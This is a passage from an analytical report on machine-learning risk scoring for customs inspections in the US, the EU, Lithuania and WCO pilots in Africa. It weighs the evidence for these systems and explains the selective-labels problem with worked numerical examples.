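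CBP's own checks were unlikely to reveal how common these errors were. Each port director reviewed at most 20 shipments per question and filled in a worksheet. CBP then counted worksheets with errors instead of shipments with errors, so a worksheet with errors in one shipment counted the same as one with errors in 20. The resulting compliance rate was above 93 percent, and CBP responded by checking every other year instead of every year.

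After the audit, CBP issued a December 2015 policy that set criteria for waivers, and supervisors now have to approve any waiver that falls outside the standard reasons. Since May 2016, CBP has been able to produce a report that lists each port's high-risk shipments with no recorded outcome. GAO closed all four of its public recommendations.

### Machine learning in CBP's targeting today

In a November 2023 letter to CBP, the Senate Finance Committee (2023) cited testimony that the agency used "advanced machine learning models" to try to stop fentanyl. The committee suggested that such models could also find goods made with forced labor and speed up legitimate trade, but warned that they could make enforcement less effective without proper guardrails.

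DHS's latest AI inventory, released in January 2026, lists 238 uses of AI, 83 of them at CBP. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), 49 of CBP's uses are in law enforcement. These totals include tools for travelers, so they don't show how many models score cargo. In February 2025, the department's inspector general found that an earlier inventory had initially left out 66 uses that DHS was required to report. DHS has since revised the January 2026 inventory, and FedScoop reported that CBP removed the high-impact rating from a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason.

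CBP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Supply Chain Management* (2025), a slide presentation to an Asia-Pacific trade forum, describes three uses of AI closer to cargo scoring: finding unusual patterns in trade data, predicting smuggling attempts and identifying high-risk shipments. CBP claims that AI identifies high-risk shipments more accurately than traditional methods, but the slides contain no results.

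CBP also buys analysis from private companies. Since 2023 it has worked with Altana, which maps supply chains, to find goods linked to forced labor, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement*. A two-year partnership with Tru Identity, which sells trade-compliance software, gives CBP insight into tools that capture product details missing from a normal entry. In October 2025, CBP hired the supply-chain company Exiger to help detect illegal transshipment, according to BriefGlance's *AI-Powered Supply Chain Security* (2025). Exiger, which has a commercial interest in how large the problem appears, also produced one of the estimates of illegal transshipment that the White House later used.

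The White House says CBP has built machine learning and large language models into its existing targeting platforms. It does not say whether these models change the national security score, replace some of its rules or produce separate scores.

### The Detective Border

The White House's transshipment report of August 13, 2026, proposes joining such tools into an "AI-enabled Detective Border." The system would combine shipment data, routing histories, tariff codes, ownership records and evidence of what factories can produce. The White House names four main methods, which could each be applied to the container of cables from Vietnam:

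- **Anomaly detection** looks for departures from normal trade, such as an odd route for cables.
- **Link analysis** connects companies through shared owners, addresses or suppliers. It might show that the importer and a Chinese cable maker have the same owner.
- **Capacity validation** compares exports with what a factory could make. A plant with equipment for 50,000 assemblies a year should not be exporting 400,000.
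- **Mirrored-flow verification** compares the trade records of different countries. It might reveal that similar cables left China for Vietnam shortly before the container sailed.

Software would also compare X-ray images and packaging with the declaration. This could catch the wrong goods in a container, but it would be less useful for detecting a false claim of origin.

How much of this exists is unclear, because the White House describes it in several different ways:

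| Part of the system | White House wording | Implied status |
|---|---|---|
| AI in CBP's current targeting | "already being leveraged" | Working |
| Software that checks scans and packaging | scanners and models "now analyze" them | Working |
| One platform joining the four methods | an "emerging AI architecture is fusing" them | Emerging |
| Constant analysis of global trade data | "continuously ingests and analyzes," but also "The U.S. needs a system capable of" doing so | Contradictory |
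| Telling lawful investment from fraud | "should help distinguish" | Expected |
| Checking every shipping document | "should pass through an AI-driven net" | Goal |
| The Detective Border as a whole | "being developed" | In development |

A Bloomberg article in Fortune likewise says at first that the administration "is developing" the system, but later lists it among tools that "are being deployed." The safest reading is that CBP uses some of the components but is still building the combined system. The claim about scanners is also uncertain, because CDO Magazine describes a request in which CBP asked companies for AI to help analyze X-ray scans, since there were more images than its officers could handle. Some ports may already have such software, but the request suggests that CBP needs much more of it.

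### Illegal transshipment or a relocated factory

The strongest argument for the system is that it could combine evidence of a falsely declared origin that officers can't see at the port. Software can compare factory output, company ownership and foreign trade records for millions of shipments. It may also connect a new shell company to one that CBP has already caught. American trade investigators concentrate on the cases with the largest potential payout, which can take years to build while the goods keep arriving.

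But many of the same signs appear when a company has really moved production. After the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, many firms opened factories in Vietnam, Cambodia and other countries, often under Chinese ownership. If a Chinese cable maker moves its assembly line to Vietnam, the new plant has a Chinese owner, buys Chinese parts and suddenly starts exporting to America. Chinese ownership, financing and components are all on the White House's list of signs that goods are "China-linked," but none of them means that a declared Vietnamese origin is false.

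Evidence about production is more useful. Exiger looks for goods that enter and leave a third country under the same six-digit tariff code, with similar values and close timing. It treats a stay of less than 90 days as a sign that nobody manufactured anything there. This method would distinguish a warehouse that relabels finished cables from a plant that imports wire and connectors. It could still wrongly flag locally made cables if Vietnam imported Chinese cables for its own use while a local factory exported similar ones.

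A perfect inspection that included the factory and its records could establish where the cables came from and what work was done in Vietnam. Officials would still have to decide whether that work was enough to change their country of origin. The White House complains that the standard comes from case law instead of a precise statute, and that some imports meet the letter of the law but not its spirit. A model trained to find all China-linked goods would flag some lawful imports even with perfect data.

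More than 40 countries appear on the White House's list of transshipment risks, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. The White House threatens penalty tariffs, sanctions and loss of market access for governments that relabel or reroute goods. Some trading partners have signed agreements that let the parties set rules of origin so that the benefits don't go largely to third countries. But governments may have mixed motives for enforcing such rules, because rerouted trade brings them jobs, port fees and tax revenue.

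SupplyChainBrain reports that even American importers in good standing face surprise duty adjustments and more frequent flags. Janet Labuda, a customs consultant at the shipping company Maersk, said some clients had asked how they could trust the data behind AI tools. She answered that a company using the same data and methods as CBP would at least be "on the same sheet of music." This could help an importer predict CBP's questions, but errors in the shared data would lead both to the same mistakes.

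The White House has not published a hit rate for the Detective Border, and it says it is too early to know the net effect of its policies.

### What Executive Order 14411 adds

President Trump signed Executive Order 14411, "Strengthening Customs Enforcement," on June 3, 2026. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to change its rules and practices, but doesn't itself create new legal obligations for importers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The order calls for several kinds of data that would be useful for targeting (Federal Register, 2026).

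Importers would have to disclose their ultimate owners, affiliated businesses, founding date, US assets and expected import volumes. Ownership and affiliations would give link analysis a better starting point than names and addresses. Expected volumes would let CBP notice a supposedly small company that suddenly brings in hundreds of containers. The order gave the department 180 days, or until about November 30, to "take steps" toward these changes.

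The order also calls for more detail about the goods: how they were made, the manufacturer's model number, and specifications such as composition, grade or size. These details would help CBP detect misclassification and undervaluation. For example, CBP could more easily judge whether $4 is a plausible price for a cable assembly if it knew the exact model.

Under another provision, importers would have to submit whatever information the foreign exporter gave its own customs agency before shipping to the United States. The department had until about September 1 to take steps toward this requirement. If the Vietnamese exporter declared the cables at $8 each and the American importer declared them at $4, the difference would be obvious. The filing would do less to expose a false origin, because an exporter who lied to American customs could tell the same lie in Vietnam. The record from when the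 cables left China would be more revealing, but the provision doesn't clearly cover that earlier shipment.

CBP must also sort importers into risk tiers based on their compliance history, enforcement actions and audit results. It must define a standard of "good standing" that also considers their affiliates' records, and importers that lose this standing cannot import. As with other scores based on past violations, a dishonest importer that officers rarely inspect could keep a good rating, and new disclosures alone would not correct this.

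The order also calls for annual public reports on enforcement and requires the department to report to the president by June 2027 on how well the changes have worked.

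## Risk scoring in the European Union and other high-income countries

The European Union has one tariff and one customs law, but 27 national customs authorities enforce them, and each decides which shipments to inspect. A model trained on records from the whole Union would therefore learn from 27 different sets of inspection habits. In September 2026 the EU adopted a law that creates a central customs authority and a shared database, though most importers won't have to use the database until 2034. Meanwhile, national authorities are building their own models, and Lithuania uses one to read X-ray images of trucks and trains.

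### How the EU divides the work

Before goods arrive, carriers and other businesses send safety and security data to Import Control System 2, the EU's shared system for advance cargo information. Importers also file a declaration with a national customs authority. They have some choice of country, because they can pay duty where the goods enter the EU or move the goods on and pay in another member state.

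The European Commission, the EU's executive, can set common risk criteria for national authorities to apply. The criteria describe a risk, list the signs that should lead officers to select a shipment or company, and specify the type of check to make. Each national authority also runs its own risk analysis and makes the final decision about what to inspect.

National governments acknowledged in the Council of the EU's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), their agreed text for the new law, that under this arrangement the EU had no central capacity for risk analysis and no common view of which risks should come first. The European Court of Auditors had already concluded in a 2021 special report that poor harmonization of customs controls was harming the EU's financial interests.

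Some differences in inspection rates between countries are justified. A rail crossing from Belarus and a large container port handle different goods, so they don't need to inspect the same share. But even justified differences cause problems for a model trained on data from both.

### Why labels from different countries don't match

Suppose two member states each receive 1,000 shipments of cables. In each country, 50 shipments are fraudulent and another 100 contain harmless clerical errors. The first country inspects 100 shipments at random and records every mistake it finds. The second opens only the 10 most suspicious shipments, finds 4 frauds and ignores clerical errors. On average, their records would look like this:

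| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| True fraud rate | 5% | 5% |
| Inspection rate | 10% | 1% |
| Recorded violations | 15 | 4 |
| Hit rate | 15% | 40% |
| Recorded violations as a share of all shipments | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Cables entering the two countries are equally risky, but a model trained only on inspected shipments would rate those entering the second country as almost three times as risky as those entering the first. A model that counted uninspected shipments as clean, as Laporte's did in Senegal, would instead rate cables entering the first country as almost four times as risky.

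Even if both countries inspected every shipment perfectly, which would remove the distortion from selection, the first would record 150 violations and the second 50, because they define violations differently. Comparable labels therefore require a shared definition as well as better inspection.

Official statistics can mislead in similar ways. According to Lithuanian Customs' *2025 Annual Report*, laboratory tests led to a new tariff code for about 80 percent of the goods sampled that year. In the United States, CBP counted samples whose duty rate changed, which came to 32 percent in fiscal year 2015. A corrected code can carry the same rate as the wrong one, so the two percentages could differ even if both laboratories had tested identical goods.

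A developer could add the member state as an input, but the model would then learn how each country inspects along with how much fraud it receives. Training a separate model for each country would keep the records apart, but the models for small countries would have few fraud cases to learn from.

### Searching for fraud without labels

Some researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre favor methods that don't need labels. Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust inference under Benford's law* that customs labels can be late as well as scarce. By the time a court gives its final judgment, the fraud it confirms may no longer be typical.

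The researchers instead examine the digits of all the values a trader declares. In many large and varied collections of numbers, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of values that start with the digit d:

share = log₁₀((d + 1) / d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1 percent of values should start with 1 and 4.6 percent with 9. A standard test calculates (observed − expected)² / expected for each first digit and adds up the nine results. If a trader declares 1,000 values and 150 of them start with 9 instead of the expected 46, that digit alone adds about 235 to the total. For a trader whose values follow Benford's law, the total would exceed 15.5 only about one time in 20.

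The law applies mainly to traders who deal in many different goods. The researchers suggest a minimum of one distinct good for every five transactions, which would exclude a company that imports the same few cable assemblies every month. Rounding can also disturb the digits in honest declarations. An odd result is therefore a reason to look more closely at a company, but it doesn't show which of its shipments, if any, are fraudulent. Traders who know about the test can invent values with plausible first digits, and the researchers designed stricter tests to catch them.

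### What the 2026 reform changes

The EU adopted its new customs code, Regulation 2026/2108, on September 16, 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal three days later, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation* (2026). The code creates the EU Customs Authority, based in Lille, France, and the EU Customs Data Hub, which will gradually replace national customs data systems. The Authority now legally exists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). But most of the code, including its rules on risk management, doesn't apply for another year.

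| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | The code enters into force |
| September 2027 | The risk management rules start to apply |
| July 2028 | Importers of goods sold online from outside the EU must send their data to the hub |
| March 2031 | Other importers may use the hub instead of filing declarations |
| March 2034 | All importers must use the hub, and customs declarations end |

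The Authority will analyze hub data for the whole Union and recommend inspections to national authorities. Until the end of June 2028, the Commission may do this work instead. According to the Council of the EU, national authorities will continue to run their own risk analyses and decide what to inspect. However, they will have to follow each recommendation or give reasons for not doing so ("comply or explain"). The Authority must also limit its recommendations when a customs office lacks the staff to follow them.

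The Council of the EU's *European Union customs authority* page gives the Authority's planned staff as about 285, while another Council page gives about 250. Lithuania's customs administration alone employs 1,893 people. A staff of the Authority's planned size could run a model for the whole Union, but it would depend on national officers for almost every label.

If the Authority recommends 100 inspections and national officers carry out 70, the other 30 have no inspection results to use as labels, only the officers' reasons for skipping them. Those 30 probably differ from the 70 they inspected, since officers may skip the shipments that look safest to them or take longest to unload.

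The most useful change for machine learning may be the requirement that authorities enter the result of every check in the hub, whether they chose the shipment through national analysis, common analysis or random selection. Developers could then account for how each shipment was selected. The Commission still has to specify exactly what officers record, and how comparable the labels are across countries will depend heavily on those details.

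The code also allows officers to draw conclusions about goods they haven't examined. If they check part of a consignment, the result applies to all of the same goods in it, unless the importer successfully challenges it. If they find a violation, they may also treat similar goods in other consignments as non-compliant unless the importer proves otherwise. This could make enforcement much faster. But if the hub stored these conclusions as ordinary findings, a model could count one discovery many times.

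### How the AI Act treats scores for goods

The new code requires any AI in the hub to comply with the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. The Act imposes extra duties, such as requirements for data quality and human oversight, on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, does not include scoring goods for customs inspection. The closest entries are point 6, on law enforcement, and point 7, on migration and border control, but the risk assessments they cover are of people, such as suspects and travelers.

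Under Recital 59 of the Act, AI intended for administrative proceedings by customs authorities should not count as a high-risk law enforcement system. A score that ranks containers by expected unpaid duty would therefore normally fall outside the category. A system that profiles individual importers to detect crimes might fall within it, because point 6 covers the profiling of people in criminal investigations.

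The customs code makes an authority responsible for anything it does through the hub, including decisions that software makes automatically.

### Lithuania's DIRVA

Lithuanian customs officers scan much of the traffic from neighboring Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad. In 2025 they X-rayed every loaded truck and 76,846 of the 161,758 rail wagons that came in, or 48 percent. Taking the images is quick. When a scanner at the Kena rail crossing began trial operation, LRT (2022) reported that it could handle trains moving at up to 60 kilometers per hour.

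Reading the images takes longer. Lithuanian Customs has around 1,000 images to analyze each day when all its border posts are open, according to the WTO's *Smarter Screening*. Analysts have up to 30 minutes for a train of about 60 wagons, or about 30 seconds per wagon. They used to spend some of that time matching wagons with declarations by hand.

Lithuanian Customs and the technology company Novian built DIRVA to take over the routine work and help analysts decide where to look. It processes each scan in several steps:

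1. It checks whether the image is usable and, if not, gives a reason for scanning again.
2. It identifies the type of vehicle, so that it can use an algorithm suited to that type.
3. It reads the vehicle's number and finds the matching declaration. For wagons, it compares the numbers on both sides where possible, since a mistake could send officers to the wrong wagon.
4. It looks for anomalies, gives the vehicle a risk score as a percentage, and draws a box around any suspected undeclared item.

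DIRVA then ranks the vehicles by risk. If analysts spent 10 seconds on each of the 50 lowest-ranked wagons in a train, they would have more than two minutes for each of the other 10. But if the ranking is poor, analysts will hurry past the wagons that deserve the most attention.

An analyst at headquarters always decides whether to repeat a scan and whether officers should open a vehicle. The inspection result then goes into DIRVA, where developers can use it to evaluate and retrain the models.

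The project took about two years and cost about €2.2 million, including maintenance. The annual report contains no hit rate or other detection figures for DIRVA, so it doesn't show whether analysts find more contraband with the system than they did without it. Seizure totals don't show this either, because they reflect much more than scanning. In 2025, for example, 81 percent of cigarette smuggling cases came from criminal intelligence.

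Lithuania also introduced a machine learning model in 2025 to check whether the values on declarations are credible and estimate how much extra duty may be due. That year, officers checked the values and tariff treatment of 15,648 consignments and assessed €22.9 million in additional taxes. In 2024 they had checked 20,697 and assessed €18.6 million. The average per consignment rose from about €900 to €1,470, but the report doesn't show how much of this was due to the model. A few large cases or changes in tariffs could also have raised the average.

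### What images can teach a model

An X-ray image gives customs evidence that doesn't come from the importer. Customs has an image of every vehicle it scans, but it confirms the contents of only those that officers open. In 2025, Lithuania had images from Kena for 77,000 of the wagons that arrived and none for the other 85,000 or so. A model could learn the true contents of only those scanned wagons that officers had also opened.

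This shortage of labels mainly affects DIRVA's search for hidden goods, the only task that needs a physical inspection to check the results. Developers can test the first three steps on as many images as they like, because a person can look at any image and judge whether it is blurred, what type of wagon it shows and what number is painted on the side.

Developers can partly address this by staging examples. Open Access Government (2016) describes ACXIS, a European project that planned a shared database of cargo scans in a standard format, including mock-up scans. Someone who hides cigarettes in a load of timber for a mock-up scan knows where they are, so the label is certain. But, as with CBP's mock shipments, a model trained on such scans learns the hiding places its developers think of, and smugglers may use others.

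ACXIS also planned for officers to annotate images and share them with other agencies. Annotations take less effort than inspections, but they record only what an officer saw in the image. If officers miss well-concealed goods, a model trained on their annotations will learn to miss them too.

Other customs administrations are pursuing the same approach. Krebbers's master's thesis, *On the application of deep learning methods in the real world*, studied the classification of container scans. It was supervised partly by Dutch Customs, which controls the port of Rotterdam. Outside the high-income countries, *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes image analysis as one of several models in Indian Customs' risk management system.

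If inspectors opened every scanned vehicle and identified everything inside, each image would have a correct label for hidden goods. But images reveal little about price or origin, which also limits the Detective Border's image software. An image score can therefore complement a score based on declarations but can't replace it.

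## World Customs Organization models and pilots in lower-income countries

Customs officers in some lower-income countries check nearly every shipment and want to check fewer. Since 2019, the World Customs Organization (WCO) has helped develop free fraud-detection models that could identify which shipments to let through. The models have done well on old records. The WCO and its partners launched a live trial in Nigeria in 2020, but they do not appear to have published its results.

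### Countries that inspect almost everything

Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, used import records from four African countries, which they call M, C, N and T. Officers there inspected nearly 100 percent of imports by hand. Fraud rates ranged from 1.6 percent in M to 8.2 percent in T, so most inspections found no fraud. Mai and colleagues consider inspecting nearly everything unsustainable, and all four administrations plan to inspect less.

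Inspecting less is riskier for a government that relies heavily on customs revenue. Park, Kim and Cha (2022), in *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*, note that import duties make up a substantial share of tax revenue in many countries. Suppose a bad model lets more fraud through and duty collections fall by 5 percent. A government that gets 30 percent of its tax revenue from duties would lose 1.5 percent of its total tax revenue, compared with 0.05 percent for one that gets 1 percent from duties.

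Near-total inspection gives these countries a label for almost every shipment, which few richer countries have. But if a country uses a model trained on those labels to cut its inspection rate to 10 percent, it will no longer get labels for the other 90 percent.

### What BACUDA offers

BACUDA (Band of Customs Data Analysts) is the WCO's project for bringing data analysis to its members. The WCO launched it in September 2019 with South Korea's Institute for Basic Science and Taiwan's National Cheng Kung University, and a Korean customs fund pays for it. Customs administrations supply records of individual imports, which the researchers use to develop models.

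DATE, the project's first fraud model, is open source, so an agency can download the code and train the model on its own past inspections. A poor country pays no license fee, but it still needs usable records and someone who can run the software, even for the simpler LITE DATE.

Another BACUDA model, AI-HS, recommends tariff codes. It converts a written description of the goods into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions are close together, and suggests codes based on the description's distance from those in past declarations. If an importer described the Vietnamese cable assemblies accurately but declared a code with a lower duty rate, an officer could notice that AI-HS recommended a different one. An importer who also falsified the description could defeat this check.

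Trade records are confidential, so the researchers also released artificial declarations and code for simulating inspections. Cha and Kim (2021) explain in *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*, their slides for a WCO conference, that agencies can also run the simulator on their own data.

The WCO counts more than 4,000 enrollments in BACUDA's online courses, but this figure doesn't measure how many agencies use the models.

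### The Nigerian pilot of 2020

Nigerian customs and the WCO launched a pilot against undervaluation on March 2, 2020. Tin Can Island Port, near Lagos, was to analyze incoming declarations with BACUDA's algorithms, while Onne Port was to use traditional analysis, according to the WCO (2020). The plan was to compare the two ports' results.

That design may not have lasted. In May 2020, the World Customs Organization described the pilot as a test of DATE on live import data from both ports. If officers at Onne also acted on DATE's scores, the pilot no longer had a port for comparison.

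Neither the WCO nor DATE's developers appear to have published a comparison of the two ports. The IBS Data Science Group's *BACUDA* page, which summarizes the developers' work, lists five papers on DATE, exploration, concept drift, knowledge sharing and artificial data. None is a report on the pilot.

Even a published comparison might have been hard to interpret. If officers recorded violations in 12 percent of inspections at Tin Can Island and 6 percent at Onne, the algorithm might have been better at choosing shipments, or importers at Tin Can Island might have cheated more. A stronger design would have randomly assigned shipments within each port to one method or the other.

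DATE's developers, Kim and colleagues, wrote in the 2022 version of their paper on active learning that they had piloted the model in a live environment and found that concept drift "could be fatal to the model performance." Concept drift is change over time in the trade or fraud patterns a model has learned. They gave no figures with this remark and did not name the port.

The pilot began just as the COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting trade, which may have made the drift unusually severe. Performance could also have dropped because DATE was trained on values that Nigerian officers had already corrected, whereas in live use it would have received the importers' original figures. Without published results, nobody outside the project can tell how much each problem contributed.

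Mai and colleagues simulated several years of inspections at a reduced rate, retraining a model on the shipments it had selected. Always choosing the highest-scoring shipments worked best in countries M and N, but did poorly over time in C and T. Country N is almost certainly Nigeria, because its records match DATE's training and test data in dates and number. A simulation based on Nigeria's past records would therefore have suggested that drift was not a serious concern there.

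### Sharing knowledge without sharing declarations

A country with few past inspections could learn from its neighbors' records, but trade data contain business secrets, and by law the original records must stay in their own country. Park and colleagues designed a system called DAS to transfer knowledge from one country (the source) to another (the target) without sharing those records.

1. The source country selects the 5 percent of its inspected declarations that look most like fraud. It removes importers' names, country names and detailed descriptions of the goods.
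2. It trains a neural network on these declarations. The network turns each one into a list of numbers, placing frauds near other frauds and honest declarations near other honest ones.
3. It groups similar declarations and keeps only the average of each group, called a prototype. There are 500 prototypes for fraud and 500 for honest trade.
4. The target country receives the trained network and the prototypes, then continues training on its own inspections.

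When the target country scores a declaration, the network measures its similarity to each prototype by multiplying their two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. It turns these similarities into weights with the same attention formula as DATE, so the most similar prototypes count most. It then takes the weighted sum of the prototypes, adjusts how much of it to use, and adds the result to the declaration's own numbers before predicting fraud. In one example, the target country's own model missed an undervalued shipment of televisions, but the system caught it using similar frauds from the source country, including undervalued telephones.

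Park and colleagues tested DAS on more than 8 million declarations from the four African countries that Mai and colleagues studied. The table shows how much of the missing duty each country would recover by inspecting 5 percent of imports, first with DATE trained only on its own data and then with knowledge from the other three.

| Target country | Declarations | DATE, own data only | DAS, with sharing | Improvement |
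|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million | 4.7% | 54.4% | 11.7 times |
| C | 1.90 million | 8.5% | 23.4% | 2.7 times |
| N | 1.93 million | 18.4% | 74.0% | 4.0 times |
| T | 4.17 million | 15.4% | 32.9% | 2.1 times |

These results are the basis for the paper's claim that countries may benefit "up to 2–11 times in fraud detection." The improvement is in revenue recovered, not in the number of frauds caught, and the largest gain is relative to a very weak baseline. Inspecting 5 percent of shipments at random would recover about 5 percent of the missing duty on average. DATE recovered 4.7 percent in country M, so it did no better than chance.

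DATE did so badly because Park and colleagues trained it on only 1 percent of each target country's labels. In country M that is at most 4,200 declarations, of which about 67 would be fraudulent. The benefit of sharing shrank as they raised the proportion of labels toward 10 percent.

The researchers also chose the 1 percent at random. A real agency that inspected so few shipments would mostly pick suspicious ones, so its labels would represent its trade less accurately. The shortage of labels was artificial, since all four countries had inspected nearly everything. A country that kept doing so would need its neighbors' knowledge much less.

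The prototypes, the most original part of the system, contributed little. In country M, the full system recovered 54.4 percent of the missing duty, compared with 51.8 percent for a version without prototypes and 52.4 percent for one with prototypes filled with random numbers. Most of the gain therefore came from the pretrained network and the other changes to the model. The gain was measured against ordinary DATE, so some of it may have come from a better design rather than from sharing.

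Sharing can also make results worse. When country N started from a DATE model trained in country M, without the new design, the share of duty it recovered fell from 18.4 to 10.2 percent. A pattern that signals fraud in one country may be normal in another, and officers may define fraud differently, as in the EU.

Park and colleagues believe it is nearly impossible to recover confidential information from the prototypes. As evidence, they show that the declarations they used differ from ordinary trade, but they don't report trying to extract anyone's data. Their test also covered only the last month of each country's records, so it can't show how long shared knowledge stays useful. Cha and Kim presented the system as a proof of concept, and countries would still have to agree on a legal basis for sharing.

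### Results from Senegal and Niger

An offline test applies a model to old records. In a pilot, an agency tries the model on live shipments for a limited time or at a few places. In routine use, the model has become part of daily work.

| Program | Stage | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| DATE on Nigerian records from 2017 | Offline test | 92.7% hit rate at a 1% inspection rate |
| DATE at Nigerian ports | Pilot | No figures; a warning about concept drift |
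| DAS in four African countries | Offline test | 2.1 to 11.7 times as much duty recovered |
| Laporte's weighted average in Dakar | Offline test | 90% of infractions found in 9.2% of declarations |
| Niger's data unit and inspector contracts | Routine use | More duty collected and faster clearance |

Laporte's results for Senegal are encouraging because his method needs little computing power or specialized skill. But his test overstates how well the method would work on new declarations.

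Some developing countries have hired private companies to inspect imports or analyze risk. In *Inspecting Less to Inspect Better* (2012), Geourjon, Laporte and colleagues argue that a government should not buy both services under one contract. A company that double-checks imports has to stay independent of customs to prevent collusion, while one that helps modernize risk analysis has to work closely with customs. They add that companies selling risk analysis rely entirely on data from their own inspections. A government that depended on such a company could lack the records it needed to build its own model.

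Niger chose to keep its data analysis inside the customs service. In 2020 the service invited its own employees to apply for a new data unit. It gave ten of the 42 applicants a four-week course in programming and data analysis, then selected five, according to the World Bank's *A new approach to customs reform in Niger*. The five use open-source tools and receive substantial monthly bonuses.

The unit's best-documented work evaluates inspectors rather than shipments. Niger adopted a system of performance contracts from Cameroon, Togo and Madagascar, in which each inspector agrees to targets for revenue, clearance times and fighting fraud, and the unit calculates the results. In the first nine months, frontline inspectors collected an additional CFAF 731.9 million, or more than $1 million, compared with CFAF 63 million over the same period before the contracts. Average clearance time fell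 from 8.76 to 3.29 hours.

The additional duty equaled only about 0.3 percent of annual customs receipts. The unit introduced the contracts at all the main offices, so no similar offices remained for comparison, and changes in trade may explain part of the improvement. A colonel in Niger's customs service and the WCO's head of research wrote the World Bank article, so it isn't an independent evaluation.

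Still, the size of the change is a warning for anyone building a risk score in Niger. Collections at the first line of control rose more than tenfold, and fraud probably didn't rise that much. Inspectors probably looked harder, or reported frauds they would once have ignored. A model trained on inspections from before the contracts would have learned from many fraudulent shipments recorded as clean, even if officers had opened every one of them.

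Niger also has basic work left to do on risk management. The TFA Database's *7.4* page, which tracks the risk management commitment under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, lists an indicative date of December 2021 for Niger and a definitive date of December 2027. Niger has asked for training, servers and a database to help meet it.

### What agencies reported in 2025 and 2026

BACUDA's manager, Jo (2026), writes in *Data Governance as the Foundation for AI in Customs* that many WCO members have begun using AI and machine learning in their operations. Baker McKenzie's *South Africa customs authorities accelerate modernisation through AI* (2026) lists Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa among the African countries deploying such systems. These reports of adoption don't measure how much fraud the systems catch.

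Jo also warns that many members try to adopt models before cleaning up their data, which may be inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent between computer systems. Tight budgets and changes in senior management make the cleanup harder, because it takes years and a new director may have other priorities. Inspecting every shipment would not fix these data problems, just as it would not fix CBP's faulty examination records.

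The WCO is trying to build up the small data teams. From January to April 2026, it trained twelve officials in Seoul from twelve countries, including Botswana, Fiji, Honduras, Kenya and Zambia. The WCO (2026) says they studied programming, statistics and machine learning, and designed models for problems in their own administrations. Another WCO (2026) account says they also practiced with LITE DATE and AI-HS on artificial data and used a WCO tool to assess how ready their agencies were for AI. One trained official can start a project, but the agency may be unable to maintain it if that person leaves.

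Models built into existing customs software may reach more countries. UNCTAD develops ASYCUDA, a customs system that many developing countries already use to process declarations. The *ASYCUDA Yearbook 2025* (2025) describes a live demonstration of AI-assisted classification and risk management inside the software, though a demonstration is an earlier stage than a pilot. A built-in model would spare each agency the work of connecting its own, but it would still need local inspection results for training.

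The head of Nigeria's customs service told Techsoma Africa that AI-enabled scanners already help image analysts predict what imported goods are. A detailed study has also examined clearance times at Tin Can Island Port, where officers were to test BACUDA's algorithms. WCO's *Nigeria Marks International Customs Day with Launch of Time Release Study Report* announced the study's release in January 2026. The study can help Nigeria find where goods are delayed, but measuring whether an algorithm finds more fraud would take a separate test.

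## What can be learned when only inspected shipments have labels

Customs officers try to open the shipments most likely to be fraudulent, so the shipments they inspect are not typical of the agency's trade. Researchers call the resulting records selective labels, meaning labels that exist only for cases selected for examination by an earlier decision.

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. One of their examples was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, called verification bias. It arises when only the patients doctors choose to test get a definite diagnosis.

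### The fraud rate customs sees and the one it needs

Let X be a shipment's recorded features. Let Y be 1 if the shipment contains a violation, and let S be 1 if officers inspect it. The agency needs P(Y=1 | X), the probability that a shipment with features X contains a violation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that a model trained on inspection records instead estimates P(Y=1 | X, S=1), the same probability among only the shipments officers chose to inspect.

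The two are related as follows:

P(Y=1 | X) = P(S=1 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, S=1) + P(S=0 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, S=0)

The agency can calculate every term on the right except the last, the fraud rate among shipments it did not inspect. The two chances of fraud are equal if, among shipments with the same recorded features, inspection is unrelated to fraud. Statisticians call this condition selection on observables. It holds if officers choose shipments at random, or if they rely only on information that is also in X.

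The condition fails when officers act on useful cues that nobody records. Suppose 1,000 containers of Vietnamese cables have identical features in the database, but 100 have seals that look tampered with. Of these, 40 are fraudulent, compared with 18 of the other 900, so the true fraud rate is 5.8 percent. If officers open only the 100 with odd seals, they record a hit rate of 40 percent. A model trained on those inspections without data on the seals would then give all 1,000 containers a 40 percent chance of fraud, about seven times the true rate.

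An unrecorded cue causes this bias only if it predicts fraud. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) found that the unrecorded factors influencing New York City judges mostly made their bail decisions worse. Customs officers may do better, as American inspectors seemed to when they overruled the computer in GAO's 1989 audit.

### A group that nobody inspects

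Even random inspection leaves a gap in the labels if it covers only some of the trade. Suppose customs receives 2,000 shipments in group A, of which 10 percent are fraudulent, and 8,000 in group B, of which 5 percent are fraudulent. Customs considers A riskier and inspects 500 of its shipments at random.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent shipments | 200 | 400 | 600 |
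| Inspections | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Frauds found | about 50 | 0 | about 50 |

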